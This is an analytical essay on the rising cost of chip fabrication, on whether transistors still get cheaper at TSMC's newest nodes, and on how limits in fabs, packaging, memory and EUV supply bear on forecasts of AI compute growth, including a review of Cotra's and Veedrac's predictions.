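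EUV machines probably account for less than half of a fab's equipment cost. Suppose each machine exposes 100 wafers an hour around the clock. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month with 25 exposures each would need about 17 machines, at a total cost of $3.4 billion. Equipment for a $20 billion fab costs about $16 billion, so nearly four-fifths of that would go on other tools, such as those that deposit, etch and inspect each layer. Adding layers to a chip requires more of all these tools to produce the same number of wafers.

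The building makes up most of the remaining fifth. Its cleanrooms need air with a thousandth as many particles as a hospital operating theatre, according to Stanford University, because one speck can ruin a die. Materials, chemicals, maintenance and energy account for more than 60 percent of a fab's operating costs, and most of these cost about the same in every country.

### Research and design

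Each new process also takes more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many researchers semiconductor firms could employ by dividing their research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It found that maintaining the usual doubling of transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew steadily at about 35 percent a year, so progress per researcher fell by roughly 7 percent a year. TSMC's density gains have since dropped to about 6 percent a year between N2 and A14. Unless research spending has collapsed, which seems very unlikely, progress per researcher has fallen much further.

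The customer also pays to design a chip for the new process, and that cost is the same however many chips are made. If a design costs $500 million, it adds $5 to each chip in a run of 100 million and $500 to each in a run of a million. For a startup that sells 10,000 chips, it adds $50,000 to each.

A new node therefore has to save enough on manufacturing to cover the more expensive design. If the move adds $200 million to the design cost and saves $5 a chip, it pays off only after 40 million chips. Patel and Ahmad point out that this break-even volume keeps rising, and that a design error costs more to correct on a newer node. Many companies respond by staying on older nodes or by splitting a chip into several dies. AMD, for instance, makes its arithmetic circuits on the latest process and the circuits that move data in and out of the chip on an older one. Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab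 will come with a $28 billion tag* mentions AI design tools as a possible saving, though specialists for the newest nodes are also getting more expensive.

### When density outpaces cost

Transistors can become cheaper while fabs and machines become more expensive, as long as density grows faster than the cost of each square centimetre of silicon. The price of a lithography machine, for example, rose a thousandfold between 1968 and the late 1990s. The newer machines processed about as many wafers an hour, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so each square centimetre cost roughly 60 times as much to expose. Line widths shrank from 10 micrometres to 0.25 over the same period, which multiplied density by 1,600. The cost of exposing one layer of a transistor therefore fell about 25-fold.

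As a general rule, when a node doubles density, the cost of an area of silicon can rise by 40 percent and each transistor still becomes 30 percent cheaper, since 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 (Chip History, *Moore's Law 101*). Manufacturers often did better. Moore wrote in 2006 that the price of silicon had stayed near a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. With that price steady and density doubling at each node, the cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year in the first decades of scaling, according to James's *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*.

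Under this rule, a much smaller rise in wafer price is enough to stop transistors from getting cheaper when density grows slowly. A14 will be about 20 percent denser than N2, so if an A14 wafer costs 20 percent more than an N2 wafer, its transistors will be no cheaper. To make them 30 percent cheaper, TSMC would have to charge 16 percent less for an A14 wafer than for an N2 wafer, which no one expects.

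### Did transistors stop getting cheaper in 2012?

People who think transistors stopped getting cheaper long ago usually date the change to the 28-nanometre node, the most advanced that foundries (contract chip manufacturers) such as TSMC had in volume production around 2012. Stanford University's chart, which shows cost per transistor levelling off in 2012, comes from a 2019 talk by Steve Mollenkopf, then chief executive of Qualcomm. Qualcomm designs phone chips and buys its wafers from foundries, so its costs include the foundry's profit.

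Patel and Ahmad place the break in the transistor cost trend a decade later. They estimate that an N3 wafer costs about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer and holds up to 56 percent more logic. This gives 15 percent more transistors per dollar, or a cost per transistor about 13 percent lower. They call this the weakest improvement of any major process in more than fifty years. By their account, the major nodes between 28 nanometres and N5 must each have cut the cost per transistor by more.

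But the 56 percent applies only to logic in its densest form. By area, a typical chip is about 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM (fast on-chip memory) and 20 percent analogue circuits, which shrink very little. An SRAM cell is the same size on N3E as on N5. The overall density of such a chip rises only 1.3-fold, so each transistor costs about 4 percent more. SRAM and analogue circuits will limit density gains at later nodes too. If half of a chip's area does not shrink, even shrinking the logic to nothing would only double the chip's density.

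Mollenkopf's chart and Patel and Ahmad's estimates disagree about the years from 2012 to 2020 much more than about the present. Some of that disagreement comes from what they measure:

- **Wafer cost** is what the manufacturer spends, including its share of the fab. It can fall as a process matures. TSMC makes N4 wafers more cheaply than N5 wafers, because N4 needs fewer steps.
- **Wafer price** is what the customer pays, and it also depends on demand. TSMC plans to raise prices by 5 to 10 percent in 2027 on old and new nodes alike, with a surcharge of 10 to 15 percent on orders above a customer's original forecast, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*.
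- **Yield** determines how many of the transistors a customer can use. It starts low on a new node and rises over the following years, so a comparison made at launch exaggerates the cost of the new node.

A manufacturer can therefore truthfully report that its cost per transistor is falling while its customers pay more for each transistor. The customer's price matters more for projections of AI compute because it determines how much hardware a developer can buy.

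### From N3 to N2

TSMC does not publish wafer prices, so the newest comparison relies on reports. IBS put the price of an N3 wafer at about $20,000 and that of an N2 wafer at about $30,000. In July 2026, MarketBeat's *TSMC's Price Hikes Could Show Which AI Chip Stocks Have Real Pricing* repeated the $30,000 figure and the 50 percent premium over N3 without naming a source. Another estimate puts an N2 wafer at $25,000. TSMC reportedly says N2 is about 15 percent denser than N3E.

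| | N2 wafer at $30,000 | N2 wafer at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price compared with N3 | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Density gain needed to break even | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| Reported density gain | about 15 percent | about 15 percent |
| Price per transistor compared with N3 | 30 percent higher | 9 percent higher |

Lower yield adds to the cost of N2 transistors for now. MarketBeat puts N2's yield at 70 to 80 percent. If the same chip yields 85 percent on N3 and 75 percent on N2, a working transistor costs 48 percent more on N2 than on N3 at the higher wafer price, and 23 percent more at the lower one. The extra cost from lower yield should disappear as N2 matures.

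All of these prices are uncertain. Patel and Ahmad rejected the $20,000 figure for N3 as too high, and a lower N3 price would make the increase to N2 even larger. If an N3 wafer does sell for $20,000, an N2 wafer would have to sell for less than $23,000 to make each transistor cheaper, and no reported price is that low. So the claim that transistors still get cheaper looks wrong for N2, at least for the prices customers pay. Customers still buy N2 wafers because the transistors are faster and use less power.

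The cost of the fab accounts for only part of the higher wafer price. If TSMC writes off a fab over five years, one that makes 50,000 wafers a month spreads its cost over 3 million wafers. That is about $6,700 a wafer for a $20 billion fab and $9,300 for a $28 billion one. The $2,700 difference is smaller than the reported price increase of $5,000 to $10,000. Other manufacturing costs and TSMC's profit make up the rest.

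### The fab's share of an AI chip

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print. If 70 percent of them work, the wafer yields 42 good dies, and the cost of a $28 billion fab comes to $222 per good die. Nvidia's recent GPUs use two such dies, so the fab adds $444 to the cost of each GPU. TechSpot puts the price of Nvidia's flagship chip at around $30,000, so the fab accounts for about 1.5 percent of the price. Doubling the cost of the fab would add another $444 per GPU.

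The result depends on the yield, which is hard to achieve with such large dies. In a simple model, flaws fall on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−flaws per cm² × die area in cm²)

An 85 percent yield on a phone chip of 1.05 square centimetres implies about 0.155 flaws per square centimetre. At that rate, only 29 percent of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would be flawless, or 17 per wafer. If only those dies could be sold, the fab would add about $1,100 to the cost of a GPU, still less than 4 percent of its price. But designers build in spare circuits and switch off damaged ones, so manufacturers can sell many flawed dies.

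TSMC also has to earn a return on the money it puts into a fab. A return of 10 percent a year over five years raises the charge by about a third, from $444 to $586. The entire wafer costs $30,000, or about $1,430 per GPU if 42 dies work, which is less than 5 percent of the selling price. The rest of the price pays for memory, packaging, research and, above all, Nvidia's profit.

Fab costs rising at the pace of Rock's law would take a long time to change this. After three more doublings, or twelve years, the fab's share would reach about $3,550 per GPU, which would raise a $30,000 price by 10 percent. If stronger competition cut the GPU's price to $5,000, however, today's $444 would already be 9 percent of it, and further increases in fab costs would matter much more.

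The gap between a transistor's manufacturing cost and its selling price has grown large. Moore reported in 2006 that the average transistor sold for about a hundred nano-dollars (billionths of a dollar). Nvidia's chip has up to 208 billion transistors, so at $30,000 its buyers pay about 144 nano-dollars for each, more than the average price twenty years earlier. The silicon accounts for less than 5 of those 144, even at the reported price of an N3 wafer. A change in the cost of making transistors would therefore barely affect the price AI developers pay for a GPU.

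### Why cheap chips are more exposed

Silicon costs about the same per square centimetre in a phone chip as in an AI chip, but the AI chip sells for far more per square centimetre. Tom's Hardware calculated that 586 copies of a 105-square-millimetre phone processor fit on one wafer. At a yield of 85 percent, each working chip costs $40 on N3 and $60 on N2. The table compares that chip, at an assumed selling price of $100, with an AI GPU made in the same 2-nanometre fab.

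| | AI GPU | Phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips per wafer | 21 | 498 |
| Selling price | $30,000 | $100 |
| Fab cost per chip | $444 | $19 |
| Price increase if fab cost doubles | 1.5 percent | 19 percent |
| Price increase if wafers cost 20 percent more | 1 percent | 12 percent |

Buyers of cheap chips also have less reason to accept a higher price. A data-centre operator can recover an extra few hundred dollars spent on a GPU if it does slightly more work, while a phone maker can avoid paying more by putting last year's processor into a cheaper model.

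According to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), foundries have told Taiwanese chip designers to expect wafer prices to rise by 10 to more than 20 percent in 2027. The designers expect to lose 4 to 5 percentage points of gross margin if they cannot pass the increase on. They find it hardest to raise prices on low-end chips, and some are prepared to drop products or leave markets and use their wafers for more valuable chips, including custom processors.

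The research firm TrendForce attributes these increases to higher operating costs and to a shortage of capacity caused by demand for AI chips and servers. New fabs are not the main cause, since TrendForce expects the steepest increases for 8-inch wafers, which mostly come from old fabs whose owners wrote off the machines years ago. The increases still show which customers cut back first when silicon becomes more expensive.

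AI developers would bear some of the cost if phone makers stopped moving to new nodes. Commitments from Apple and Huawei helped to justify TSMC's N5 plant, and Apple was almost the only customer for the first version of N3. If such customers stayed on older processes and left half of a 2-nanometre fab idle, the remaining wafers would have to cover the fab's whole cost. An AI GPU's share of that cost would rise from $444 to $888, just as it would if the fab had cost twice as much to build.

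## Can the industry pay for and build enough fabs?

TSMC can pay for its next fabs out of its own earnings, and it spends no larger a share of its revenue on plants and equipment than it did ten years ago. Time limits it more than money does, because a fab approved now will reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Only three companies still make leading-edge chips, and TSMC, the largest by far, depends on AI spending that could fall.

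### When a node stops paying

Rising fab costs do not stop progress by themselves. A manufacturer will build a new node if it expects that

**wafers sold × (price − running cost per wafer) > cost of the fabs + cost of the research**

The left side has to be larger by some margin, because the money goes out years before any comes in.

IBS's 2-nanometre fab costs $28 billion and makes 3 million wafers in five years. We assume that developing the process costs another $20 billion, and that materials, energy and staff cost $8,000 per wafer. The table compares a manufacturer that fills one such fab with one that fills four, ignoring interest.

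| | One fab | Four fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs and research | $48 billion | $132 billion |
| Wafers in five years | 3 million | 12 million |
| Break-even price per wafer | $24,000 | $19,000 |
| Break-even price if fabs cost twice as much | $33,300 | $28,300 |
| Share of capacity it must sell at $30,000 a wafer | 73 percent | 50 percent |

Rising costs drive out small manufacturers long before the largest. At the reported N2 price of $30,000 per wafer, both the smaller and the larger manufacturer make money. If the cost of a fab doubled, the smaller one would lose money on every wafer, while the larger one would still earn a little because it spreads the same research cost over four times as many wafers.

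In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made the most advanced chips. Most dropped out over the next few nodes. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over the fabs of AMD and IBM, gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018, leaving only TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge. The remaining companies could take over the customers of those that left, which helped them pay for more expensive fabs. With only three left, most of the extra revenue for future nodes has to come from a growing market or higher prices.

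### The three that remain

TSMC still dominates leading-edge chip manufacturing. N2, its newest node, accounted for 8 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 percent in the second.

Samsung has plenty of money because it also makes memory chips, which are scarce. It forecast a third-quarter operating profit more than 780 percent higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). But it is behind TSMC on backside power delivery. Samsung plans to introduce this on a 2-nanometre process in 2027, while TSMC's version was due to be ready for production in the second half of 2026, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026).

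Intel manufactures on its 18A process, but in its July 2025 quarterly report, it warned investors that it might pause or abandon the next node, 14A, and later nodes if it could not win a significant outside customer for 14A. Intel used to recover the cost of each node by selling its own processors, and the warning implies that these sales are no longer enough. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 earnings call noted that several American companies were in discussions with Intel and Samsung, but these discussions may not lead to orders.

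Governments can pay part of the cost of a fab, and the United States supports Intel. Wei told the analyst that money and government support are welcome, but that a foundry depends on its technology, its manufacturing skill and its customers' trust. A chip designer that wants to change foundries has to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for capacity, which he said takes about five years. Wei has an interest in telling customers that switching is hard, but Intel's search for customers suggests that he is right.

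A fourth company may try to enter. Elon Musk is planning a chip plant called Terafab with Tesla and SpaceX. He hopes for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits the schedule is very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Tesla has cut its total capital spending forecast for 2026 to about $20 billion, less than IBS's estimate for a single 2-nanometre fab. TSMC has discussed using part of Terafab, but Musk insists on running the plant himself, and Wei says TSMC would have to run any plant it uses.

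### TSMC's spending

TSMC's capital expenditure has grown about sixfold in ten years, and its revenue has grown just as fast. The figures up to 2025 come from the company's annual results. The last row shows its capital expenditure budget for 2026, and its revenue for the first nine months of that year plus the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast.

| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
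|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10.2 | 29.4 | 35% |
| 2017 | 10.9 | 32.1 | 34% |
| 2018 | 10.5 | 34.2 | 31% |
| 2019 | 14.9 | 34.6 | 43% |
| 2020 | 17.2 | 45.5 | 38% |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.5 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026 | 60 to 64 | about 176 | 34 to 36% |

From 2016 to 2025, TSMC spent 39 percent of its revenue on plants and equipment. The share rose above 50 percent in 2021 and has since returned to where it started. The gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If fab costs were rising faster than what customers will pay, the share spent on plants and equipment should have ended higher, or profits should have fallen.

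TSMC also earns more cash than it invests. In the second quarter, its operations brought in NT$783 billion, and it spent NT$496 billion ($15.7 billion) on plants and equipment. In the third quarter, the figures were about NT$920 billion and NT$443 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). The company held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough for two years of capital spending at this year's rate.

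New nodes and overseas fabs reduce profits. TSMC expected the start of N2 production to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. Overseas fabs lower it by another 2 to 3 points, rising to 3 to 4 later. In the third quarter, the margin slipped to 66.4 percent. If N2 makes up 8 percent of revenue and lowers the overall margin by 3 to 4 points, its gross margin must be very roughly 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent for everything else. So N2 seems to have covered its production costs, including its share of the fabs, within its first year, although it doesn't yet contribute much towards research.

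In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave rising demand as the main reason and more expensive tools as the second, so some of the increase will go to higher prices rather than more capacity. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. It kept the budget unchanged in October, although reaching even the bottom of the range would require spending $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 percent more than in the third.

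Spending plans beyond 2026 are larger but less firm. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. In November, TSMC's board approved another $40.9 billion, bringing the year's approvals to $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). These approvals allow TSMC to spend the money, but much of it will be spent in later years.

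In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the addition would pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants, but he refused to give a schedule because it depends on the market. The $265 billion is what TSMC would spend if demand holds up, and the company can still postpone much of it.

### If AI customers stop buying

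High-performance computing brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, and phones brought in 21 percent. High-performance computing includes more than AI, but AI drives its growth. On the July call, an analyst at Arete Research suggested that TSMC's five largest customers account for more of its business than ever. Wei replied that this did not worry him because many new companies were entering the AI market. But new AI companies don't make TSMC less dependent on AI.

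Warnings of a slump have so far been premature. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) argued that AI earned too little to justify its cost, and reported that Microsoft was pausing data-centre projects and that Meta, Amazon and Google had cut GPU orders. But TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 41 percent higher than a year earlier. Fortune's argument could still prove right, and demand could now also fall if AI labs deliberately slowed the development of new models. Zavier Wong, a market analyst quoted by The Straits Times, warned that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if that happened.

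TSMC could absorb a fairly large fall in revenue. If its third-quarter revenue had been 30 percent lower and its costs unchanged, its operations would still have generated about NT$470 billion in cash, slightly more than it spent on plants and equipment. This margin shrinks as the capital budget grows. If TSMC spent $90 billion a year, with revenue and costs as they were in that quarter, a fall in revenue of about 14 percent would push spending above operating cash flow.

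A slump would be more likely to delay a node than to bankrupt TSMC. Equipment makes up most of a fab's cost, so TSMC could put off most of the spending by leaving a finished building empty until it needed the tools. In the mild slump of 2023, TSMC's revenue fell by 9 percent and it cut capital expenditure by 16 percent, but N2 still entered volume production at the end of 2025.

A collapse in AI spending would be harder for the industry to withstand. N2 fabs would run below capacity, and customers could buy wafers on existing nodes cheaply, so they would have less reason to pay more for a new one. A14 would probably still arrive, because most of its development is done and trial production starts in 2027. The nodes after it, due in the early 2030s, would be at greater risk.

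TSMC tries to avoid building too much capacity. Wei said he believes each customer's estimate of how many chips it needs, but not the combined total, so his staff check whether the data centres and racks are really being built. He expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but does not rule out a dip before then. In November, TSMC's board approved stakes of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *TSMC to invest up to USD 1 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), although Wei had said in July that the company made no such investments. The stakes total less than 2 percent of a year's capital budget, but they tie TSMC a little more closely to the same customers.

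### Why money buys little time

TSMC (2026) told investors in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A new process node like A14 takes five to seven years, counting development, construction and the ramp to high volume. Nearly all the leading-edge chips that AI developers can buy in 2028 will therefore come from fabs that already exist or are under construction.

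More money lets a manufacturer build more fabs at once, but it barely speeds up each one. TSMC has around 20 under way, including packaging plants, compared with the usual four or five. It expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production to get more from its existing fabs. Its second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. These measures help for a year or two. But Wei said in October that demand was "still far above" what TSMC could supply, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*.

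Epoch AI argues that lead times will slow the growth of AI compute as labs spend more. It defines lead time as the period from planning a project to using the result, and estimates how it rises with the amount a single lab has invested in compute:

| What the lab needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
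| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The argument also depends on investors being cautious. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer than the last because the projects are larger, and Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

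Long lead times do not slow growth if buyers order early enough. A lab that orders 2.2 times as much every year will receive 2.2 times as much every year, whether delivery takes one year or five. Growth slows only while the delay is getting longer, or if investors wait for results before placing the next order. In 2026 TSMC has started many fabs before anyone knows what the current generation of data centres will earn, which is evidence against the idea that investors wait. The shortage supports the idea that the delay is getting longer, because even heavy spending has not produced enough wafers in time.

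The five-year delay is also less certain than the direction of the effect. Epoch AI uses a figure of one year per tenfold increase in most of its essay but eight months near the end, and it considers four months plausible. It notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects normally take one to two years. The argument applies to a lab's total stock of compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs devoted a larger share of their chips to training.

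### Skilled people

New fabs also need skilled engineers and technicians, who learn much of their work in existing fabs. In 2025, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone would allow more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. They think this makes some scenarios of very rapid AI development less likely, although a large expansion of chip production remains plausible.

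The limit of 10³⁶ FLOP is so high that it hardly affects the usual projections. An H100 running at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so reaching the limit would take some 32 trillion H100-years. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the stock grew 2.25-fold a year, as Dean projected, they would do about 6 × 10³² FLOP in total by the end of 2034, less than a thousandth of the limit. Staff shortages could still delay individual fabs, but the 10³⁶ figure is not evidence that such shortages will hold growth below Dean's rate.

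*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even an AI that did all digital office work at ten times human speed would probably not speed up chipmaking much. Such an AI could help design processes and find faults, but people would still have to put up buildings and install machines, and test wafers would still have to pass through every step.

### Packaging, memory and lithography machines

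AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as well as processor dies. CoWoS, TSMC's main form of advanced packaging, mounts GPU dies and stacks of this memory side by side on a base that connects them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory therefore limited AI chip production that year much more than fabs did.

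With AI's share at 12 percent, AI companies could get about eight times as many dies from the same fabs if they outbid every other customer. That would allow about four years of growth at 1.65-fold a year, the rate in Dean's projection. In practice AI companies can't take everything, because phones and ordinary processors need leading-edge wafers too, and AI data centres themselves use many of those processors. Logic wafers had already become scarce by 2026, even though TSMC had been increasing supply quickly. Epoch AI estimates from revenue that TSMC's 3-nanometre output rose from about 244,000 wafers in the first quarter of one recent year to 400,000 in the fourth.

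Packaging capacity was still short in July 2026. Wei said TSMC's capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB-T, a competing technology from Intel, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC has since signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries to increase supply. But TSMC's packages are also getting larger. They are now about five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and TSMC plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028, with room for up to 20 memory stacks. Each of those packages will use much more packaging capacity and memory than a current one.

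Only three large manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Their profits suggest that memory has become very scarce. Wei joked that he envied one memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, which is well above TSMC's. Such margins give memory makers a strong incentive to expand, but they too have to build fabs to do so.

ASML's output of EUV machines limits everyone who makes advanced chips. The unsigned note *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute* reports that ASML shipped 48 machines in 2025 and that analysts expect 64 to 67 in 2026 and 80 to 85 in 2027. It projects only slightly more than a hundred a year by the end of the decade, partly because Carl Zeiss, which makes the optics, can't expand quickly. A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month needs about 17 machines, so the 2025 output would equip fewer than three such fabs,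 and the output expected in 2027 would equip about five.

One machine can process about 35,000 wafers a year, enough for roughly 740,000 GPUs with two large dies each. The 48 machines shipped in 2025 could support 35 million GPUs a year if they were used for nothing else. Chipmakers will also use them for phone chips, ordinary processors and memory, so AI companies will get only part of that capacity. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July that he saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion, but by October TSMC was describing the supply of tools as tight.

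## What have forecasters concluded from these limits, and how have they fared?

Forecasters who started from the limits on chips have mostly overestimated progress in transistors and underestimated growth in AI compute. Since 2020, transistor density has grown more slowly than the industry's own roadmap projected, while the world's AI hardware has grown faster than even the forecast behind *AI 2027* projected. The most accurate forecasts treated smaller transistors as one of several sources of compute.

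### Cotra's ceiling on price-performance

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would become transformative, meaning it would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with the amount a developer could afford each year. The affordable amount depends on how many FLOP a dollar buys and how much the developer will spend. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

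Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after improving by six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold. That is half as many orders of magnitude as in the previous sixty years, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. She also sketched how computing could become 144 times cheaper over roughly the first twenty years:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
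| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with shorter numbers and better connections | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 |
| Economies of scale and further specialization | 2 |

This breakdown reverses the usual argument from fab costs. When new processes bring little improvement, chipmakers have more time to recover their research costs and buyers can keep each chip longer, so computing still gets cheaper. Heat has no separate row and affects only the threefold gain from transistors, which is less than 6 percent a year. A14 offers gains of 10 to 13 percent a year if designers use it to save power, so Cotra's assumption about future transistors was modest. Her sixfold gain from chip design also looks low, since Rubin does almost nine times as many operations per second on 4-bit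 numbers as on 16-bit ones.

The final ceiling is harder to defend. In Cotra's figures, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and can never buy more than 10²⁴. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² 16-bit operations on the most efficient CMOS chip that Ho and colleagues think possible. Even if the chip were free, that would be a hundredth of Cotra's ceiling. Switching to 4-bit numbers would still leave the total about six times too low. The last part of her millionfold gain therefore needs much cheaper electricity or a technology other than CMOS.

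At Cotra's rate of progress, that only becomes a problem around 2060, so it hardly affects her median date of 2052. By then a dollar would buy about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than a thousand times below the ceiling. She gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The levelling-off mainly makes transformative AI less likely to arrive in the later decades, when spending can't grow much faster than the economy and hardware is no longer getting much cheaper.

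Hardware has so far beaten Cotra's forecast. Her doubling every 2.5 years is 1.32-fold growth a year, while Epoch AI has measured 1.49-fold growth since 2023. If a $30,000 H100 runs for three years at a third of its peak speed, the share she assumed, it does about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar before counting electricity and networking, two and a half times her figure for 2025. A Rubin GPU would do three times as many FLOP per dollar as the H100 if it cost $40,000.

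Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra was close on spending and prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient a year, while Epoch AI's data suggest 200 percent. The difference is 1.2 doublings a year, three times the 0.4 doublings a year that she expected from cheaper hardware. Even if hardware price-performance had stopped improving in 2020, that would have affected her forecast less than this error did. When John Crox put the newer data into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

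The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That was a fair objection to the model's dates late in the century, but it matters much less if AI reaches the required level before the chip trends run out, as Astral Codex Ten now expects.

### Veedrac's room at the bottom

In 2021 a writer who goes by Veedrac argued that claimed limits on chips usually understate what physics allows. Veedrac started from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, 20 times the 50 million on the GPUs of the time. Each transistor would still take up a square about 120 silicon atoms on a side, so there would be room for more. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) summarizes the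 claim as a 20- to 100-fold improvement in density. The higher figure requires stacked chips that need little extra space for wiring and power.

Veedrac did not think fab costs would stop this. Cheaper methods, such as stamping the circuit pattern into a soft layer, might replace some lithography. If they did not, AI developers could spend more. Two billion dollars would buy 100,000 wafers at $20,000 each, a small sum compared with what governments and the richest individuals could afford.

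Four years later, Veedrac graded these claims in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. The prediction about money was right, but the one about density looks too optimistic, because TSMC's 3-nanometre processes had added only about 35 percent to the density of the best chips. Veedrac had not foreseen how badly on-chip memory (SRAM) would lag. SRAM barely shrank at 3 nanometres, and TSMC and Intel claim less than 20 percent more SRAM density for their next nodes. There has been little news of several new kinds of memory that looked promising in 2021, and Veedrac admits giving too little weight to how rarely new nanotechnologies succeed.

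Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on about 1,700 square millimetres of silicon, or about 120 million per square millimetre. That density is 2.4 times the 2021 figure and about an eighth of what the roadmap implied for 2028.

The 2021 essay left out energy, and Jacob Cannell raised it in the comments. He argued that GPUs were already limited by power, so denser transistors that saved no energy would only add dark silicon. Veedrac replied that GPUs run at speeds where extra power brings little extra performance, so a designer with twice as many transistors could run them all more slowly and get more work from each joule. Laptop GPUs do this with the same dies as desktop GPUs. But Veedrac accepted that exponential growth in transistor numbers would soon exhaust the gains from running them more slowly.

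Nvidia has since raised the power of its leading GPU from 400 watts in the A100 to at least 1,800 in Rubin. Cannell was right that using more transistors would take more power, but he underestimated how much power buyers would accept.

His objection is strongest against stacking. Veedrac imagined 100 layers of logic in a block 4 millimetres thick, with cooling channels inside it. Rubin's cooling handles up to 134 watts per square centimetre. Split among 100 layers, that is 1.3 watts per square centimetre for each, compared with an average of 86 on the H100. If the channels removed three times as much heat, as in Microsoft's best test, each layer could still use only 4 watts per square centimetre. Such a block could hold a lot of memory, but its arithmetic circuits would have to run very slowly or stay off most of the time.

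Cannell also gave a 65 percent chance that ordinary AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 percent chance that they would do a hundred times as many. Veedrac was more pessimistic. The follow-up, using an estimate from the AI model Claude, puts the gain so far at 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and the likely gain by 2028 at about 8-fold.

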